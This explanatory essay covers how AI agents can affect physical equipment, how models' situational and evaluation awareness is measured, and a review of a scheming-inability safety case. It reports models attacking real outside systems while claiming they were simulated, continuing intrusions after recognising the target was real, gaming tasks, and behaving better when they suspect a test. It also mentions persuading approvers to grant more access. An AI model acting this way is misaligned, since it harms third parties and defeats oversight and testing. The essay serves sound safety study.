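# How much knowledge and access a language model needs to affect the physical world

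## How a model's text becomes a physical effect

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. That text has a physical effect, such as opening a valve, only when a program, a machine or a person acts on it. A model's physical effects therefore depend on who or what acts on its output, as well as on what it has learned. The first chatbots relied on a person at a screen to act on their output. Companies now also run models as agents, which take an action through software tools, receive the result and then choose the next action. Some of those tools control physical equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other devices in laboratories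 and factories.

Anyone who connects a model to equipment, or decides whether someone else should, has to know how much the model must understand and have access to before it can cause a physical effect that matters. This section describes how a single output leads to such an effect.

### One output, step by step

In an imaginary office building in winter, the facilities manager has given an agent access to the heating and types that the third floor is cold.

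The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles everything the model will receive: the manager's message, a description of each available tool, and the latest temperature readings. The model then produces tokens, including a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. Here the call amounts to "write, boiler, water temperature, 65 degrees". It has no effect until the harness parses it and runs the corresponding program. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for Thea, its harness for robots, as a loop that fits in a few lines of code. Thea appends the result of each tool call to the record and repeats the loop until the model responds without a tool call. It allows only one call per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict, and the agent should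 have the result of each action before it attempts another.

A model's tool call usually has to pass a permission check before it takes effect. A permission authorises the use of a tool in a given way, with or without human approval. The harness might reject any value above 70 degrees, or hold the call until the manager clicks to approve it. The check can also be closer to the equipment. Under Anthropic's standard, each device has a driver, software that translates between computer and hardware. The driver generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An instruction in the prompt to be careful is much weaker than a permission check, because nothing blocks the call if the model makes it anyway.

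The driver reduces the call to a simple command such as "set temperature", which reaches the boiler's controller as a new set point, or target value. The model then plays no part for a while. The controller compares the measured water temperature with the set point, computes a correction and sends it to an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical change, in this case a gas valve. The valve opens, the burner heats the water and the third floor warms up. A sensor measures the result and sends the reading to the controller, which corrects again. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

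The same reading also travels, more slowly, to the harness, which turns it into text for the model's next turn. This is feedback, which means information about the result of one action that helps to choose the next. The agent is therefore part of an outer loop, with the controller's faster loop running inside it. The model doesn't need to know how to burn gas safely or how quickly to open a valve, because engineers built that skill into the controller, and the model can use it by producing one sensible number.

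Feedback from the physical world to the model is the weaker half of the loop. Wang and colleagues point out that software automatically gives an agent an exact reading of the current state and shows whether its last action worked. A failed program, for example, returns an error code. When a robot closes its gripper, no signal shows whether it is holding the cup, so somebody has to build a way to check. Even a clear signal can mislead. When protein samples foamed during trials of Anthropic's standard at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise the resulting errors as a physical failure that debugging could not fix.

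An agent that gets good feedback can make up for much of what it doesn't know. Anthropic describes Claude adjusting a laser, checking through a camera how far the beam had moved, and adjusting again. Claude then wrote what it had learned into a script that aligned the laser with a single command and no further reasoning. A script like that can keep producing physical effects after the model has stopped running.

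*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the system as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), where *M* is the model, *H* is the harness, *E* is the environment, and *U* is the user or institution that delegates authority. *M* can stay fixed while the other three change. The same model could recommend a temperature of 65 degrees, set it once the manager approves, or set it without being asked, depending entirely on *H*, *E*, and *U*.

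### Operational technology

The boiler, its controller and its thermometer are a small example of operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes. NIST includes building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks in this category, along with factories and power stations. Programmable logic controllers handle much of the monitoring and control. These industrial computers read sensors and drive pumps, valves and motors according to a stored program. A water company may have hundreds of them at scattered sites. A control centre polls them, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, shows the readings to operators and sends out new set points as required.

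Not all such systems use feedback to correct their output automatically. In some, fixed settings determine the output whatever the result. In others, a person makes the correction. For example, a sensor alerts staff in the control centre that a server room is overheating, and they switch on an extra air conditioner.

Dangerous processes usually also have interlocks, which are safety devices, separate from the normal controls, that stop a process at a dangerous limit. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically have what NIST calls a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system so that a fault in one leaves the other working, although some newer designs let the two communicate. If the safety system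 stays independent, a dangerous set point should lead to a shutdown.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels. Sensors and actuators form level 0, local controllers level 1, the supervisory systems and screens for one process or line level 2, site-wide systems level 3, and the company's business networks levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others, nine agencies from seven countries, places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Narrower predictive models are used at the lower levels. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and that owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly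 because a model may respond too slowly. This guidance describes custom and good practice, not a technical barrier. Within nine months of its publication, Anthropic's partners had agents issuing commands directly to instruments, though in laboratories and workshops rather than power stations.

### Three routes

There are three routes by which a model's output can reach something physical.

The shortest route is through equipment that someone has given the model to operate, as in the heated office. The owner has installed the driver, issued the credentials and, ideally, set the limits.

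A model can also reach equipment through computer networks when nobody intended it to. This was hard when industrial systems stood alone and ran on proprietary protocols. According to NIST, ordinary network hardware, internet protocols and remote access have since replaced much of that technology, leaving plants considerably less isolated. A typical control centre is now connected to the corporate network, and field sites accept remote logins for maintenance. CISA and its partners therefore favour designs in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system that has no standing access to the plant.

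The remaining route is a person who acts on the model's output. A technician who replaces a part on a chatbot's advice serves as the actuator. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a text-only model has fewer direct means of action but may still have substantial influence, because a well-intentioned user can follow an erroneous recommendation. This route needs no driver or network connection, and it reaches equipment that has no programmable interface, which Anthropic's standard cannot yet do. It also always includes a person who can decline to act, whereas the other two routes do so only where somebody has built in an approval step.

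In practice, the routes overlap. An operator may copy a recommended set point into a control screen, or a person may hand over the password that gives access to the network.

### What counts as material influence

Almost anything a model does has some physical effect, if only a little heat in a data centre, so a definition of *material influence* needs a threshold. The term here means a change in a physical system that would not have happened without the model's output and that is large enough to matter to the people affected. Four cases show how these two conditions work.

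If a model writes a flawless plan for flooding a tunnel, but no person opens the file and no program executes it, the plan has no physical effect, however alarming its content.

A language model can change a physical system, such as a dinner, by writing a recipe that a cook follows. If the recipe leaves out an allergen warning and a guest falls ill, the influence is clearly material. If the cook would have made much the same soup from a book, the output changed nothing. A known problem with definitions that compare outcomes in this way is that they don't count a cause when another would have produced the same result. That seems right for advice that is available everywhere, but less so when two agents send the same harmful command a second apart.

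When a language model sends a set point to a boiler, its influence is material if the floor warms up and people stop wearing coats at their desks. It has no material influence if the controller rejects the value, or if the building's timer would have raised the temperature at that hour anyway.

Suppose a malfunctioning agent emits a meaningless command that causes a pump's protective circuit to shut the pump down. The model had no purpose, no plan and no knowledge of pumps, but its influence is still material if a neighbourhood loses its water for the afternoon. Hardly anybody would call the influence of the same command material if the plumbing included a standby pump that started within seconds.

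### Steering and disturbing

The boiler and the pump also differ in whether the system is steered or disturbed. Steering a system means bringing it to a chosen state and keeping it there, while disturbing it means only knocking it out of the state it was in. Two people arguing about what AI "could do to the power grid" will quickly misunderstand each other if one means steering and the other means disturbing.

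Steering is demanding because many steps have to go right. Wang and colleagues give the arithmetic. If an agent carries out *n* steps without checking any of them, and step *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. At 85 per cent a step, ten steps come off about one time in five. Now let an evaluator check each attempt, with accuracy *α*, and let the agent try each step up to *k* times. The chance that a step succeeds and passes the check becomes

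*p*\* = *pα*(1 − *r*ᵏ)/(1 − *r*), where *r* = *p*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *p*)*α* is the chance that the evaluator calls for another try.

With five tries and a perfect evaluator, the ten-step task succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. With an evaluator that is right nine times in ten, the figure is about 82 per cent, and an evaluator that guesses at random gives no gain. These figures were calculated with a formula rather than measured on a robot. The formula treats every attempt as independent with unchanged odds, so it overstates success when a failed attempt makes the next one harder, for example by knocking a beaker to the floor. In this calculation, much of the ability to steer still comes from reliable feedback.

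Disturbing a physical process can take a single accepted command, but it is not always easy, because closed-loop controllers are designed to cancel disturbances and a well-run plant rejects unrecognised commands. Interlocks can prevent an explosion by stopping the process, but the stoppage itself may hurt people downstream. NIST describes how a small disruption could grow without anyone steering it. In its scenario, the communications link of a transmission grid's control system fails, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that also affects refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

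Both disturbance and steering can be deliberate or accidental. An effect is deliberate if a person chose the output, or the model's planning produced it, in order to cause that effect. An intruder who trips a pump on purpose causes a deliberate disturbance. Steering is accidental if, for example, an agent that works in Fahrenheit is trying to heat water to 65 degrees Celsius and sends the number 149 to a controller that works in Celsius. The controller will heat the boiler towards 149 degrees Celsius, which nobody intended, until the high-limit cut-out stops it.

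A single bad change made through privileged access can accidentally cause great damage if ordinary controls fail to catch it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) cites two such accidents, neither of which involved a language model. On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an erroneous code deployment sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes.

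### Scales of severity

"Large enough to matter" covers everything from a ruined sample to a catastrophe, and two published scales help with the upper end.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, in which Google DeepMind claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, which refers to death or severe injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage, and on the risk levels of Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They offer Knight Capital's loss as a clear case of severe harm, although it was only about half their $1 billion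 threshold.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, were after something different, a way to grade the loss of human control over an AI system. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They rank events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguish three degrees:

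- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion in economic damage.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage or suffering, which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion threshold is Stix and colleagues' inflation-adjusted version of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which used it to classify cyberattacks on data as national-level events. The same assessment set the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at only $100 million, which is arguably the better guide for pumps and boilers. The researchers acknowledge another weakness, which is that they use one dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so both axes of their graph rest on the same measurement. The scale also covers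 only loss of control, so it would exclude a flood caused by a saboteur whose model did exactly as he asked, even if the damage ran to billions.

Both scales set the threshold for a national disaster at roughly a billion dollars or a little more. The threshold for material influence is many orders of magnitude lower, at about the level of an office being too cold.

### The objection that AI has no body

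Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could be physically dangerous without bodies, contrary to a common objection. He writes that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money to pay for more. He compares them to a vast population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and suggests that we would be right to worry about such people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence. They suggest that such a system might need no more than a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a body as one channel of influence, alongside software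 interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

This is enough to answer the objection. The heated office example makes the same point without speculation, since the third floor was warmed with no robot involved.

The reply shows that channels exist in general, but not that a particular model has one or could use it well. Karnofsky's argument concerns hundreds of millions of coordinated copies with human-level skills, and he calls his account of how they might avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative". The experiments in which models call software tools demonstrate tool use under test conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki state that they do not establish reliable operation of critical infrastructure. Zhu and Cai caution that one completed run in any demonstration proves feasibility but gives little idea of how often later runs will fail. The objection is also partly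 right, since a model without a body can do only what somebody has built an interface for or is willing to do on its behalf.

What a model can do through the channels it has depends on its knowledge of its circumstances, its world model and its access. Knowledge of its circumstances includes situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and the setting it is running in, and site knowledge, which is knowledge of one particular physical system. A world model is an internal means of predicting what state will follow from a given state and action. Access consists of the tools, connections and permissions through which the model's output can reach anything. The agent in the heated office needed very little knowledge or ability to predict, because the manager had supplied the access and the boiler's controller corrected for most of what the agent could not predict.

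## Situational awareness: what a model can know about itself, its deployment and a site

Control-room designers and AI safety researchers use the term "situational awareness" differently, and both meanings are relevant to a model that operates equipment.

The older meaning of situational awareness comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), the engineer Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving the elements of an environment, understanding what they mean and projecting how they will change in the near future. For example, a dairy operator might notice that a tank is 80 per cent full, realise that milk is still flowing in while the outlet valve is shut, and expect an overflow in ten minutes. She already knows what she is and that the dairy is real.

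A language model may have to work out what it is and what situation it is in, and AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" mainly for this kind of knowledge. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, applied the term to a model's understanding that it is a machine-learning system that people are training in a particular way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, treat it as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the model itself and its current context, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. By their definition, a model that can recite facts about itself but never uses them when it acts has little situational awareness.

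From here on, "situational awareness" has its AI safety meaning. In that sense, most of what the dairy operator knows is site knowledge, and her forecast of the overflow comes from her world model. Saying that a model knows something means only that it can state the information or act on it, and implies nothing about consciousness. Situational awareness also comes in degrees. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which bears on whether severe harm requires such awareness, Cotra and Ngo's work establishes only that it comes in degrees.

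### Four kinds of knowledge

A model that controls a boiler could know, or fail to know, four separate things about its position.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | It is a language model whose training text ends at a certain date | Training; the developer's instructions in the prompt |
| Evaluation awareness | This is a trial before release | Clues in the prompt and surroundings |
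| Connection knowledge | The "write" tool changes a real boiler | Tool descriptions; results of earlier calls; probing |
| Site knowledge | The third floor is on heating circuit B, which is now at 40 degrees | Documents; sensor readings; notes from earlier sessions |

Developers train a model to give its own name, and its training text includes a great deal about language models in general but much less about the model's own release, which comes later. That gap can mislead the model about other matters, such as whether its environment is real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test on Mythos 5, a Claude model released the month before. During the test, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real stranger's software project while stating that the stranger was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment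 Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that one of the model's arguments was that the environment had to be artificial because the computers around it showed the year as 2026.

A model can cause most physical effects without self-knowledge, as the agent in the heated office could by setting the boiler. It needs self-knowledge when its plan depends on facts about itself, for example if it leaves a script to run the boiler overnight because its session will end at six.

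A model usually has to infer whether it is being tested, because testers rarely tell it. It doesn't need this evaluation awareness to produce any single physical effect, since a boiler heats water the same way either way. Evaluation awareness matters over a longer period, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass every trial on a test rig, get its owner's approval to run unsupervised, and then behave differently in the building.

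A model usually learns what its tools connect to from their descriptions, which may be vague or wrong. A tool called "write" could be connected to a simulator, a spare controller on a workbench or a real boiler. The model can test the connection by sending a command and checking the readings, but a good simulator returns the same readings as a real boiler. Mythos 5 had this problem in simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues built after the incident. It inspected the security certificate of what appeared to be GitHub, the code-sharing site. It concluded in one transcript that a genuine certificate proved the site was real, and in another that the certificate was part of the simulation.

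A model can affect the physical world without connection knowledge, but it needs that knowledge to choose or avoid an action because of its real effect.

A model can have connection knowledge without evaluation awareness, or the reverse. For example, a company can test a model on live equipment, or use one every working day on a simulator that trains staff. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measure the two separately. They use *simulation awareness* to mean whether a model thinks the services it reaches are simulated, and *evaluation awareness* to mean whether it thinks it is in a test of its alignment, that is, of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

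A model can learn general site knowledge from training text, such as how pasteurisers work and how engineers usually label their valves. Training text cannot supply the level in a particular tank this morning, and it seldom includes a particular dairy's piping diagram, so the owner has to provide those facts or the model has to look them up. The reference file that a driver generates under Anthropic's hardware standard can provide them. The command that tripped the pump required no site knowledge, but steering usually requires a good deal of it, or enough feedback to acquire it.

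An agent can also get any of this knowledge, or mistakes about it, from its own notes. When a long task produces more text than a model can take in, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary that the model writes. In the AISI incident, these summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, so the model later encountered its own early guess as background fact.

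### Measuring what a model knows

*Taken Out of Context* (Berglund et al., 2023) was one of two early studies that set the pattern for measuring situational awareness. It tested whether a model could act on a fact about itself that appeared only in its training data. Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of the chatbots' answers. They then prompted the model in English as Pangolin and checked whether it answered in German. Models could do this only when the training text described the chatbot in many different wordings, and larger models did better. The experiment matters for safety because a model that had read about a test in training might recognise that test later with no hint in the prompt.

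Laine and colleagues (2024) then built the Situational Awareness Dataset, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model knows facts about language models or what they can influence. Others test whether it can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, follow instructions that depend on knowing which model it is, or tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models they tested did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Scores on general knowledge tests only partly predicted the results, and training a model to be an assistant raised its score on this benchmark but not its general knowledge.

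Those results are out of date, since several generations of models have followed. The benchmarks also focus on self-knowledge and evaluation awareness, so they are a poor guide to whether a model could cause physical effects. A model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to identify which valve feeds which tank.

Later work has concentrated on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested at a rate of 1 to 2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for later experimental models. By February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were warning in the second *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

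Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the cases where it recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 per cent.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This shows that the model's internal activity contains information distinguishing the two, but a probe alone can't show that the model uses it.

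Anthropic has also tried to measure whether models act on their awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. The post reasonably criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether models behaved better or worse when they noticed the test, since both would count the same in the score.

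A more direct method is to change what the model has reason to believe and compare its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Hobbhahn describes an effect in the same direction, in which models misbehave covertly more often when researchers remove their awareness of being tested and less often when researchers add it.

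### What the 96 per cent figure measures

In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, the highest published figure (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

This measures only evaluation awareness. It does not show whether the model could identify which of its commands would reach a real machine, or whether it had any information about such a machine. A model could correctly identify a test and still mistake a real pump for a simulated one.

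Even as a measure of evaluation awareness, the figure is incomplete. It counts cases where the model considers that it might be in a test, even if it doesn't conclude that it is. The figure also comes only from tests, so it doesn't show how often the model wrongly suspects a test during real use. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100 per cent without being able to distinguish tests from real use. Such false alarms do happen. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for simulation awareness in the company's own internal use, where the work was real.

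The researchers' own results varied widely with the kind of awareness they measured and how they measured it. They ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clearly stated target, and recorded whether the model attacked an outside party instead. In only 2 per cent of runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The models ranked differently again on simulation awareness. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent, and the other models in fewer than 10 per cent.

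Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model often suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and the researchers say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. The same doubt would apply to a model that had behaved perfectly for a month on a test boiler.

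### Knowing something and acting on it

Critics of situation awareness, Endsley's concept in human factors, have pointed to a circularity. Investigators infer from a pilot's wrong move that he lost situation awareness, then explain the move by that loss. Endsley responded by measuring awareness separately from performance, which involved freezing a flight simulator, blanking the displays and asking the pilot what was going on.

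Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Mythos 5. They started from the record of the July incident, at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code, and replaced its tools with simulated ones. In one branch they let the model continue the task, and in the other they asked it about the stranger it was targeting. They also added up to 16 clarifications to its summary of earlier work, saying that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was live.

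After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in every run. Also adding a section that forbade the attack reduced this to 3 runs out of 25. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the target was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were the only models that showed a clear gap.

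The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, because every clearly invalid argument they catalogued supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task. The most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. The evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises and relies heavily on the models' own words, but it shows that a questionnaire can overstate situational awareness in Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's sense. For example, a model might correctly answer that a boiler is real and then operate it as though it were not real.

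### When a test reaches real systems

A model can also be wrong about its connections because somebody misinformed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. In September, Anthropic reported that a wider search had raised the number of incidents from three to four.

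The three models in the July account responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was not, partly because of the 2026 date and partly because it did not recognise the authorities behind the certificates, which were genuine. An experimental model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped on its own when it noticed that the machine belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise.

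Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, and regards the episodes as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The false prompt explains how the attacks began, but it is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, which had worked out the truth.

The models were right that they were in a test but mistaken about where their commands went, and the commands still worked. All of these systems were computers, but the models' position would be the same if they were controlling pumps in a plant.

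### Two hard cases

Suppose a dairy is considering two models. The first can give its name, its developer and the date its training text ends, and it knows that it runs inside a harness that will eventually stop. It knows nothing about this dairy. The second has the full piping diagram, the code for every valve and sensor, and the safe limits for each. It mistakes the plant for a staff-training simulator, but its commands are live. Which model is closer to having a physical effect?

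As described, the model with the diagram is closer to having a physical effect, but only that model has a connection to the plant. A fair comparison would give both models the same access.

If neither model has a connection, neither can move a valve directly. The model with the diagram is still more likely to affect the dairy, because a technician could enter its recommended setting on a control screen and the setting would make sense. The other model can offer only textbook advice.

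Suppose both models now have the same live tool and permission to use it. The model with the diagram, which wrongly believes it is working with a simulator, might lower the pasteuriser's temperature to see what happens. If the dairy has the usual safety valve, the valve sends the under-heated milk back to be heated again, and the dairy loses an hour's production. This model has the right code and a valid value, and its false belief removes its main reason to be careful. The model with only self-knowledge has a list of several hundred codes such as TV-114. It could cause a disturbance by guessing, but it could not yet control the process deliberately.

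That ignorance may not last, though. If the model can read the sensors, it can change one value slightly, see which reading moves, and gradually map the plant. The other model's mistake could last longer, because the readings from a real dairy look just like those from a good simulator.

When a model has to obtain access that nobody has given it, knowing what it is and how people supervise it can become more useful than a piping diagram. It might need to find out who approves its tool calls and persuade that person to grant more access. A false belief can also make a model harmless by accident. If it wrongly thinks the exercise is only on paper, it might describe the valve change in its report instead of making it.

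In a dairy that has already connected its equipment, the model with the diagram is closer to having a physical effect. Whether a command moves a valve depends on whether the command is valid and where it is sent, and any judgment the model makes about the valve affects neither.

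## Does severe harm require situational awareness?

The dairy example suggests that a model can do physical damage while badly mistaken about where it is. But Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) needs situational awareness, among other things, to cause severe harm. If that is right, a plant owner could learn a lot about how dangerous an agent is by testing what it knows about itself and its surroundings.

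*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which set its own threshold for severe harm, examines this argument in detail. Six reviewers each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, with little contact with Google DeepMind. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, a common method in safety engineering for countering the bias of whoever wrote the safety case. They praised the safety case for being unusually explicit about its structure and several of its weaknesses.

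### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both great skill at acting unnoticed and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as its results on tests of both show.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Let *H* mean that the model causes severe harm, *S* that it has the skill at acting unnoticed, and *A* that it has basic awareness. The argument is then

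*H* → (*S* and *A*); not *S* or not *A*; therefore not *H*.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A developer who argues this way doesn't have to prove that the model has good goals, which is much harder than showing that it lacks an ability.

The "or" in premise 2 makes the developer's job even easier, because one missing ability is enough. But suppose the tests show convincingly that a model lacks situational awareness and leave its skill at hiding in doubt. The conclusion then depends entirely on the claim that severe harm requires awareness, and a single counterexample to that claim defeats the argument. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that the developer show that the model lacks both abilities, so that if severe harm turns out not to require one of them, the argument can still rest on the other.

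### When the deployment supplies the facts or the access

The reviewers object that a model with no situational awareness of its own could still cause severe harm if somebody put the relevant information in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. For example, a harness at a water company might list every pump, its safe limits and the name of the engineer on duty, so the model would not have to discover any of it.

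Google DeepMind could answer that a model that has read all this and can use it now has situational awareness, so the harm would still have required it. That seems correct by definition. However, it supports premise 1 but weakens premise 2, because testing the model without that prompt would no longer show what the deployed system knows. The reviewers outlined a typical deployment as eleven components, including the people who assign and review work, the memory, the access controls, the monitors and the tools. Google DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself.

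A second objection is that a privileged account, a leaked password or an overly broad tool can give a model access it would otherwise have to work out how to get. Redefining awareness doesn't answer this objection. In one of the reviewers' hypothetical scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent change systems closely tied to a live cloud service. The agent alters how the service routes traffic and writes a plausible summary. The change passes the automated checks and a colleague approves it. An ordinary variation in load then sets off a cascading failure that hits airlines, payment processors and hospitals. The only ability the reviewers list as necessary is writing and modifying code. Awareness would help, but the agent could cause the failure without it. The reviewers consider the scenario moderately plausible where a company has no further safeguards.

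They also checked the literature behind premise 1, the need for basic awareness. Google DeepMind described this as expert consensus, citing Cotra and also Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. Cotra describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its training, which supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but she does not say how much or how to measure it. Ngo and colleagues also discuss failures that require no awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances.

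The safety case also cites the measurement studies by Berglund, Laine and their colleagues when discussing how much awareness matters, but those studies don't identify a level at which awareness becomes dangerous. None of this literature shows that severe harm requires at least a "basic" level of awareness. The safety case also never defines "basic", so nobody can tell how low a score would have to be to be reassuring.

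### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Google DeepMind argued by analogy with employees that a model would need great skill at acting unnoticed to cause severe harm. It said that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled. The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without hiding anything.

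One such case was the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. Nobody had to break in or deceive anyone, because CrowdStrike already had a trusted channel into those machines and the checks that should have stopped a bad update failed.

In August 2012, Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent out about 1,500 orders a second for 45 minutes. The firm lost about $170,000 a second, or more than $460 million in all. No person could have reviewed the orders one at a time once the code was running, so the time for a check was before deployment.

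Both cases show that one accepted change can do enormous damage if it goes through a sufficiently privileged channel. They are good evidence against the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, although Knight Capital's loss was purely financial and below the reviewers' threshold.

These cases are weaker evidence about awareness. The staff at both companies knew what they were and where they worked, but they didn't know the change was faulty. The programs that did the damage had no awareness at all. If a language model had written the same CrowdStrike update and the company had released it the same way, the same machines would have crashed, whatever the model knew about itself.

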